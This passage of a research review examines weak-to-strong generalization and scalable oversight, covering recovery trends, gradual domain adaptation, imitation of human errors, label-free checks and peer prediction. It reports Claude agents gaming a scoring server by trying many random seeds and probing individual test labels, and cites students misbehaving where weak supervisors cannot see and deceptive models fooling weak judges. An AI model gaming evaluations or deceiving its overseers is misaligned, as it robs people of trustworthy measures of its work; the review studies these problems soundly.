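Adding rounds of training alone doesn't seem to be enough to cross a large gap. EleutherAI found no consistent benefit from a second round of training on the student's own labels. To be useful, an intermediate model has to contribute something, such as new knowledge or mistakes that are easier to correct.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) offers some theory of the best number of steps for a related problem. It treats oversight as a contest between a trusted model and a more capable untrusted one. If the trusted model wins, the untrusted model becomes the trusted one in the next contest. The trusted model must win every contest, so the probability of overall success is the product of the probabilities of winning each one.

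They rate the models on the Elo scale from chess, where an opponent with a lead of d points leaves a player with this chance of winning:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

In the simplest version, splitting a total ability gap of D points into n equal steps gives d = D/n − e, where e is the overseer's advantage over an equally capable opponent. The table works this out for an invented gap of 800 points:

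| Steps | Success if e = 400 | Success if e = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

With the advantage, four steps are best, and a wider gap would require more. Without it, even a small step is more likely to fail than succeed, so extra steps only add chances to fail. A chain of students trained on weak labels similarly needs each step to be reliable enough to make up for the greater number of steps, although a training step can partly succeed.

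Gradual domain adaptation is closer to weak-to-strong training in one respect, because it also trains a model on another model's labels. The aim is to adapt a classifier trained on one kind of data, such as upright digits, to very different data, such as heavily rotated digits. The classifier labels slightly rotated digits, a new classifier trains on those labels, and the process repeats with larger rotations.

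*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) proves that the error in this process grows at most exponentially with the number of steps, and gives an example where the growth is exponential even with unlimited unlabelled data. If each step multiplied the error by 1.5, an initial error of 1% would become 7.6% after five steps.

He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a much better bound under milder assumptions. For a fixed total shift in the data and a fixed number of examples per step, the part that depends on the number of steps T looks roughly like this:

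aT + b/√T

Suppose the total error from crossing the gap in n steps is a·n + b/√n. The first term is the error that accumulates with each step, and the second shrinks because more steps bring in more data. With invented values of a = 0.5 and b = 8, the total is 8.5 for one step, 6 for four and 10 for sixteen, so an intermediate number of steps is best here.

*Gradual Domain Adaptation in the Wild* (2021) found such an optimum in experiments with altered pictures. With the total amount of training fixed, adding steps improved accuracy up to a point, beyond which the accuracy of ordinary self-training fell rapidly. Accumulated errors could explain the decline, but so could the shorter training at each step. A chain of language models with a fixed training budget would involve the same trade-off between the number of steps and the amount of training at each one.

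The best number of steps for a weak-to-strong chain can't be taken from these results, because in gradual adaptation the data change while the type of model stays the same. In a weak-to-strong chain the models get larger, and each new student may be capable enough to correct some of the errors in the labels it receives. In the most direct comparison of chain lengths, by Bao and colleagues, a single step worked best.

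## What the trends imply for students beyond human ability

In nearly all of these experiments, a small model supervises a larger one on tasks that people can already do. The research is motivated by the case where people are the weak supervisors and the student outperforms them. Forecasting that case means extrapolating the trends well beyond the measured range.

### A constant PGR leaves a growing shortfall

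Suppose PGR doesn't depend on the gap at all. A supervisor with 70% accuracy trains three students of increasing ability, and each recovers half of its gap:

| Ceiling | Student | Gain over supervisor | Shortfall from ceiling | PGR needed for a 5-point shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 5 points | 5 points | 0.50 |
| 90% | 80% | 10 points | 10 points | 0.75 |
| 98% | 84% | 14 points | 14 points | 0.82 |

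The strongest student gains the most, but it also falls furthest short of what it could do. The shortfall is

shortfall = (1 − PGR) × (ceiling − supervisor)

so PGR has to rise with the gap just to keep the shortfall constant. In the GPT-4 family, it rose with student size on language tasks, but it stayed roughly flat on chat preferences and fell on chess.

Weak supervision also becomes the main source of error as students get stronger. The weakest student is wrong on 25% of the questions, and training it on correct labels would remove only 5 of those 25 points. The strongest is wrong on 16%, and correct labels would remove 14 of the 16 points.

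Those errors matter most if the student is a reward model, because training a new model against its scores rewards the new model for exploiting them. Burns and colleagues list as an open question whether a reward model with a high PGR would stay reliable under such training.

### What an extrapolation needs

To place people on one of these curves, researchers need a measure of the capability gap that applies to them. Compute and parameter counts won't work because people have neither. Researchers can compare people and models by task performance, but only on tasks with known answers. Engels and colleagues measure the gap in Elo instead of compute, and find that oversight success rates decline further when the overseen system is stronger.

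Extending the trend to students beyond human ability also assumes that it continues. Burns and colleagues leave open whether scaling laws can predict a student's errors across many orders of magnitude. A threshold during pretraining, like the one Yao and colleagues propose, could make a trend among weaker students misleading. Even a smooth rise in PGR has to level off, and small differences in the final level matter. With a gap of 28 points, a PGR of 0.8 leaves a shortfall of 5.6 points, while a PGR of 0.95 leaves 1.4.

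Finally, without correct labels, researchers can't measure a student's ceiling, so they can't tell whether the student has reached it or could still improve a great deal.

### The case for optimism

A model that can write a complicated program should also be able to tell whether the program does what the user asked. Burns and colleagues use this example to argue that people only need to show a superhuman model which task they mean, without teaching it anything. That may take little information however capable the model is. If larger students also copy fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, as in the GPT-4 family, supervision should get easier as students become more capable.

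An experiment with real human labels supports part of this argument. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task that pretrained models do far better than people. Five annotators reached an estimated 60% accuracy. The paper's method uses no human labels and instead searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The method matched the 80% accuracy achieved with correct labels. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels, only 53.8% of which were right, did worse. The model evidently had knowledge that could be elicited without human labels.

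The main reply is that pointing the model to the right task may be harder than it sounds. The same paper gives a deliberately impossible example, in which the "better" of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun. The method fails because nothing the model has learned about good poems suggests that rule.

A more worrying case would be two rules that are both familiar to the model, such as "say what is true" and "say what people believe". The two rules give the same answer wherever people are right. Where people are wrong, the labels they provide fit the second rule, so training on more of these labels would push the model towards the wrong task.

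### The case for pessimism

The upward trend on language tasks may be the exception, since it didn't appear in chess or chat preferences. In Li and Cai's theory, which uses simple models, a student inherits whatever part of the supervisor's error it can represent, so a more capable student will usually inherit more. Burns and colleagues similarly conjecture that if two students are equally good at a task, the one that is better at imitating the supervisor's labels will generalize worse.

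However, changes to training can raise recovery even when the gap is wide. Using intermediate students did so on chess, and extra training on unlabelled text did so on preferences. A student may also be able to copy its supervisor's mistakes without learning to do so. GPT-4 had more than enough capacity to copy its supervisors, but it copied fewer of their mistakes than smaller students did.

That reply works only as long as the supervisor's mistakes are harder to learn than the task. Whether this will be true of human supervisors is perhaps the most important uncertainty in the comparison. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic about it.

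### Human mistakes may be easier to imitate

A language model learns in pretraining to predict what people write, including their misconceptions. It gets no comparable training in predicting a small language model's mistakes. A future student may therefore easily imitate a human labeller's answers, and might give human-level answers even if it could do better. Burns and colleagues call this problem imitation saliency.

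In their most direct test, each question came with the supervisor's answer, and recovery nearly disappeared. This is an extreme case, because no model will see each labeller's answer next to the question. Real human supervision presumably lies between that test and the ordinary experiments.

Burns and colleagues suggest a more realistic test in which third-grade children supervise today's strongest models. The supervisors' mistakes would be human, but adults would know the correct answers and could measure the ceiling. In a related design called sandwiching, a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, so the more capable group can check how well the less capable group supervised it.

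### Superhuman knowledge may be harder to bring out

The other problem is pretraining leakage. Today's students were pretrained on text by people who can do the tasks, sometimes including questions much like those in the test. Text written by people can't contain superhuman answers, so a superhuman model may have acquired its best abilities through reinforcement learning or as a by-product of other training. Such abilities could be harder to elicit.

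Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning. If so, the strong results that the largest GPT-4-family students achieved with five-example prompts are a poor guide to how well a short prompt will draw out superhuman knowledge.

The experiment with DINO image models avoids leakage. DINO learned from pictures without category labels, so nobody could have prompted it for an answer. The researchers froze its features and trained only a new classification layer, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 pictures. On 10,000 other pictures, both DINO students outperformed AlexNet.

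Weak labels can therefore bring out knowledge that a model never saw anyone express. But the stronger student's PGR was 0.42, compared with 0.58 for the other, so there is no sign that recovery rises with the gap once leakage is removed. A comparison of two students with different architectures can't settle that question. The test also doesn't show whether students would imitate human mistakes, since the weak labels came from AlexNet.

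### Claude's search for better methods

If the method matters as much as the gap, better methods could change the forecast. In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which its model Claude searched for better methods. According to the technical report by Wen and colleagues, the supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred.

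Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel. Each could propose a method, train models and share findings with the others. They could not see the correct labels, but a server that held the labels returned a PGR for every set of predictions. The work took five days and 800 combined hours, and cost about $18,000. The best method reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for Anthropic's human researchers.

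Each copy started from a different, loosely worded suggestion, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these suggestions, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still nearly tripled the human result.

One of the methods, with a PGR of 0.93, shows how a student can help to correct its labels:

1. It looks inside the student for a direction that separates contradictory answers, using no correct labels.
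2. It gives more weight to weak labels that agree with this direction and much less to those that don't.
3. It trains the student on the reweighted labels.
4. It then adjusts the student to give confident answers that stay consistent when the two chat answers swap places.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues similarly suggested looking for properties that a good student should have and that researchers can measure without knowing the correct answers, such as consistency and some disagreement with the supervisor.

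The 0.97 should be treated with some caution because the agents could submit as many predictions as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest. Others worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

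### Did the methods work elsewhere?

Results on other tasks are more informative, because the agents developed the methods only on chat. The researchers applied two of the methods to mathematics and code, adjusting only their settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics solutions and 0.47 on checking code, the latter about twice the best human-tuned result. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. It relied on the student's judgments from before training, which were much weaker on code.

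The methods partly carried over, but a plausible explanation for the failure is discouraging for the hardest tasks. A method that corrects labels with the student's existing judgments helps least where those judgments are poor or hard to elicit.

There is little evidence on larger models. In the trial with Anthropic's production data, which used the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method tested as the most effective one, but the technical report identifies it as the one with a PGR of 0.78 on chat, not the one with 0.97. The trial therefore doesn't show that the best method fails at scale.

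A follow-up from Anthropic in August 2026 was more successful but measured something different. Claude looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and sycophancy, and its methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those it had developed them on. In one test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the behavior of an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, it closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score on the safety benchmarks, while the released version closed 72%.

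Here the weaker model did research instead of labelling answers, so the 65% isn't a PGR. Both experiments also gave Claude a score to improve. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because it has a single objective measure of success, and that measure depends on correct labels. Researchers hope that methods found this way will also work on tasks without such labels, but they will need another way to check whether they do.

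### Why agreement can't show whether training worked

Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions with 70% accuracy, and a model trained on their labels disagrees with them on 20% of new questions. The model is right on 90% of the new questions if people are wrong every time the two disagree, but on only 50% if people are right every time. The disagreement rate and everything else people can calculate from their own labels are the same in both cases.

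Correct labels for some of the disputed questions would settle the matter. If the student is right on a share q of them, then

gain = share of disputed questions × (2q − 1)

With 100 correct labels for randomly chosen disputed questions, the standard error of q is at most 5 percentage points, and that of the gain is at most 2. The main obstacle is the quality of the labels rather than their number, because they must be more accurate than the supervisor's on questions where the supervisor may be wrong.

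Li and Cai prove that, for their linear students, no procedure can reliably tell whether the student gained without using correct labels. They construct two situations, and in one of them any such procedure is wrong at least half the time, even with unlimited unlabelled data. When correct labels are available, the number needed depends mainly on the size of the gain or loss. Detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many labels.

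Li and Cai also warn that randomly chosen labels can miss rare cases. If one question in 1,000 is of a dangerous type, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none.

Some evidence suggests that failures are concentrated where the supervisor is least able to notice them. *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) found that when training goals conflicted, students' misbehavior in areas their supervisors did not know about increased with the capability gap. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026), an exploratory study of eight training setups, found that a wide spread in the student's confidence was the measure most strongly associated with confident mistakes where the supervisor was uncertain.

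### Better labels for a small test set

EleutherAI argues that supervising superhuman models will require a validation set with labels more reliable than ordinary human supervision. One way to get them is scalable oversight, in which people use AI to help them judge AI. For example, a model might criticize an answer or split a problem into parts that people can check. This could be too slow for a whole training set but practical for 100 disputed questions. Scalable oversight helps only if the assisted judgments are more accurate than unassisted ones, and checking that also requires reliable labels.

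Another approach is to use correct labels from tasks that people can check. The trust filter of Uzunoğlu and colleagues does this, but it requires the checkable task to be closely related to the target task. When no person can do the target task, it may not be clear which checkable task is similar enough.

Researchers can also test a method on tasks that people do badly but that have known answers, like the one with 60% human accuracy. This shows whether the method can work under weak human supervision, but not whether it worked on a new task whose answers are unknown.

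### Checks that need no correct labels

Methods based on a model's internal consistency are attractive because they don't need human labels. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how well such methods work under realistic complications. They also tested methods that train on an easy task with known answers, in the hope that the result carries over to harder ones. Both sets of tests used Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

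One set of tests used data in which something other than truth stood out. In one test, the models had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. In another, the models had to classify political statements by either factual accuracy or political leaning, depending on the prompt. Most methods picked up political leaning whichever the prompt asked for, because it was more salient.

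Canavan and colleagues also tried training sets with almost no examples of one kind. Anyone training a model to detect malicious code would face this problem, since nearly all available code is harmless. Another test mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, to see whether the methods would be confident only about the mathematics. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining several methods helped only partly.

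Even the evaluation of these methods used some correct labels. Some of the methods find a direction that separates true statements from false ones but don't show which end is true, so the researchers chose the end that gave the better test score. On a task beyond human ability, they would have to choose some other way, and a wrong choice would reverse every answer.

### Peer prediction

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, propose a check that gets better as the gap widens. It judges an answer by how much it helps a weak model, called the expert, to predict what other models will answer:

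score = log P(other model's answer, given this answer) − log P(other model's answer)

If seeing the answer raises the expert's probability for another model's answer from 20% to 40%, the score is log 2, about 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the score is −0.69. The expert doesn't need to know the right answer. The idea is that an honest, informative answer is evidence about the world, and therefore about how other honest models will answer.

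With peer prediction, resistance to deception increased with the size gap, including at gaps of more than 100-fold, which runs against the usual trend. When a weak model simply judged the answers of deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, it did worse than guessing. Qiu and colleagues also used peer-prediction scores to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. An expert with only 0.135 billion parameters recovered most of the lost truthfulness and worked better than a 7-billion-parameter judge.

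The theoretical guarantee is narrower than these results might suggest, because it covers honesty, and an honest answer can still be wrong. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share prior beliefs, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. When beliefs differ, a similar result holds approximately for a large and varied enough group. But if all the models share a mistake, repeating it helps to predict the others' answers and earns a good score. This is a concern because Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

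Peer prediction also gives only relative scores, so it can rank students but can't show how accurate each one is or how far each is from its ceiling.
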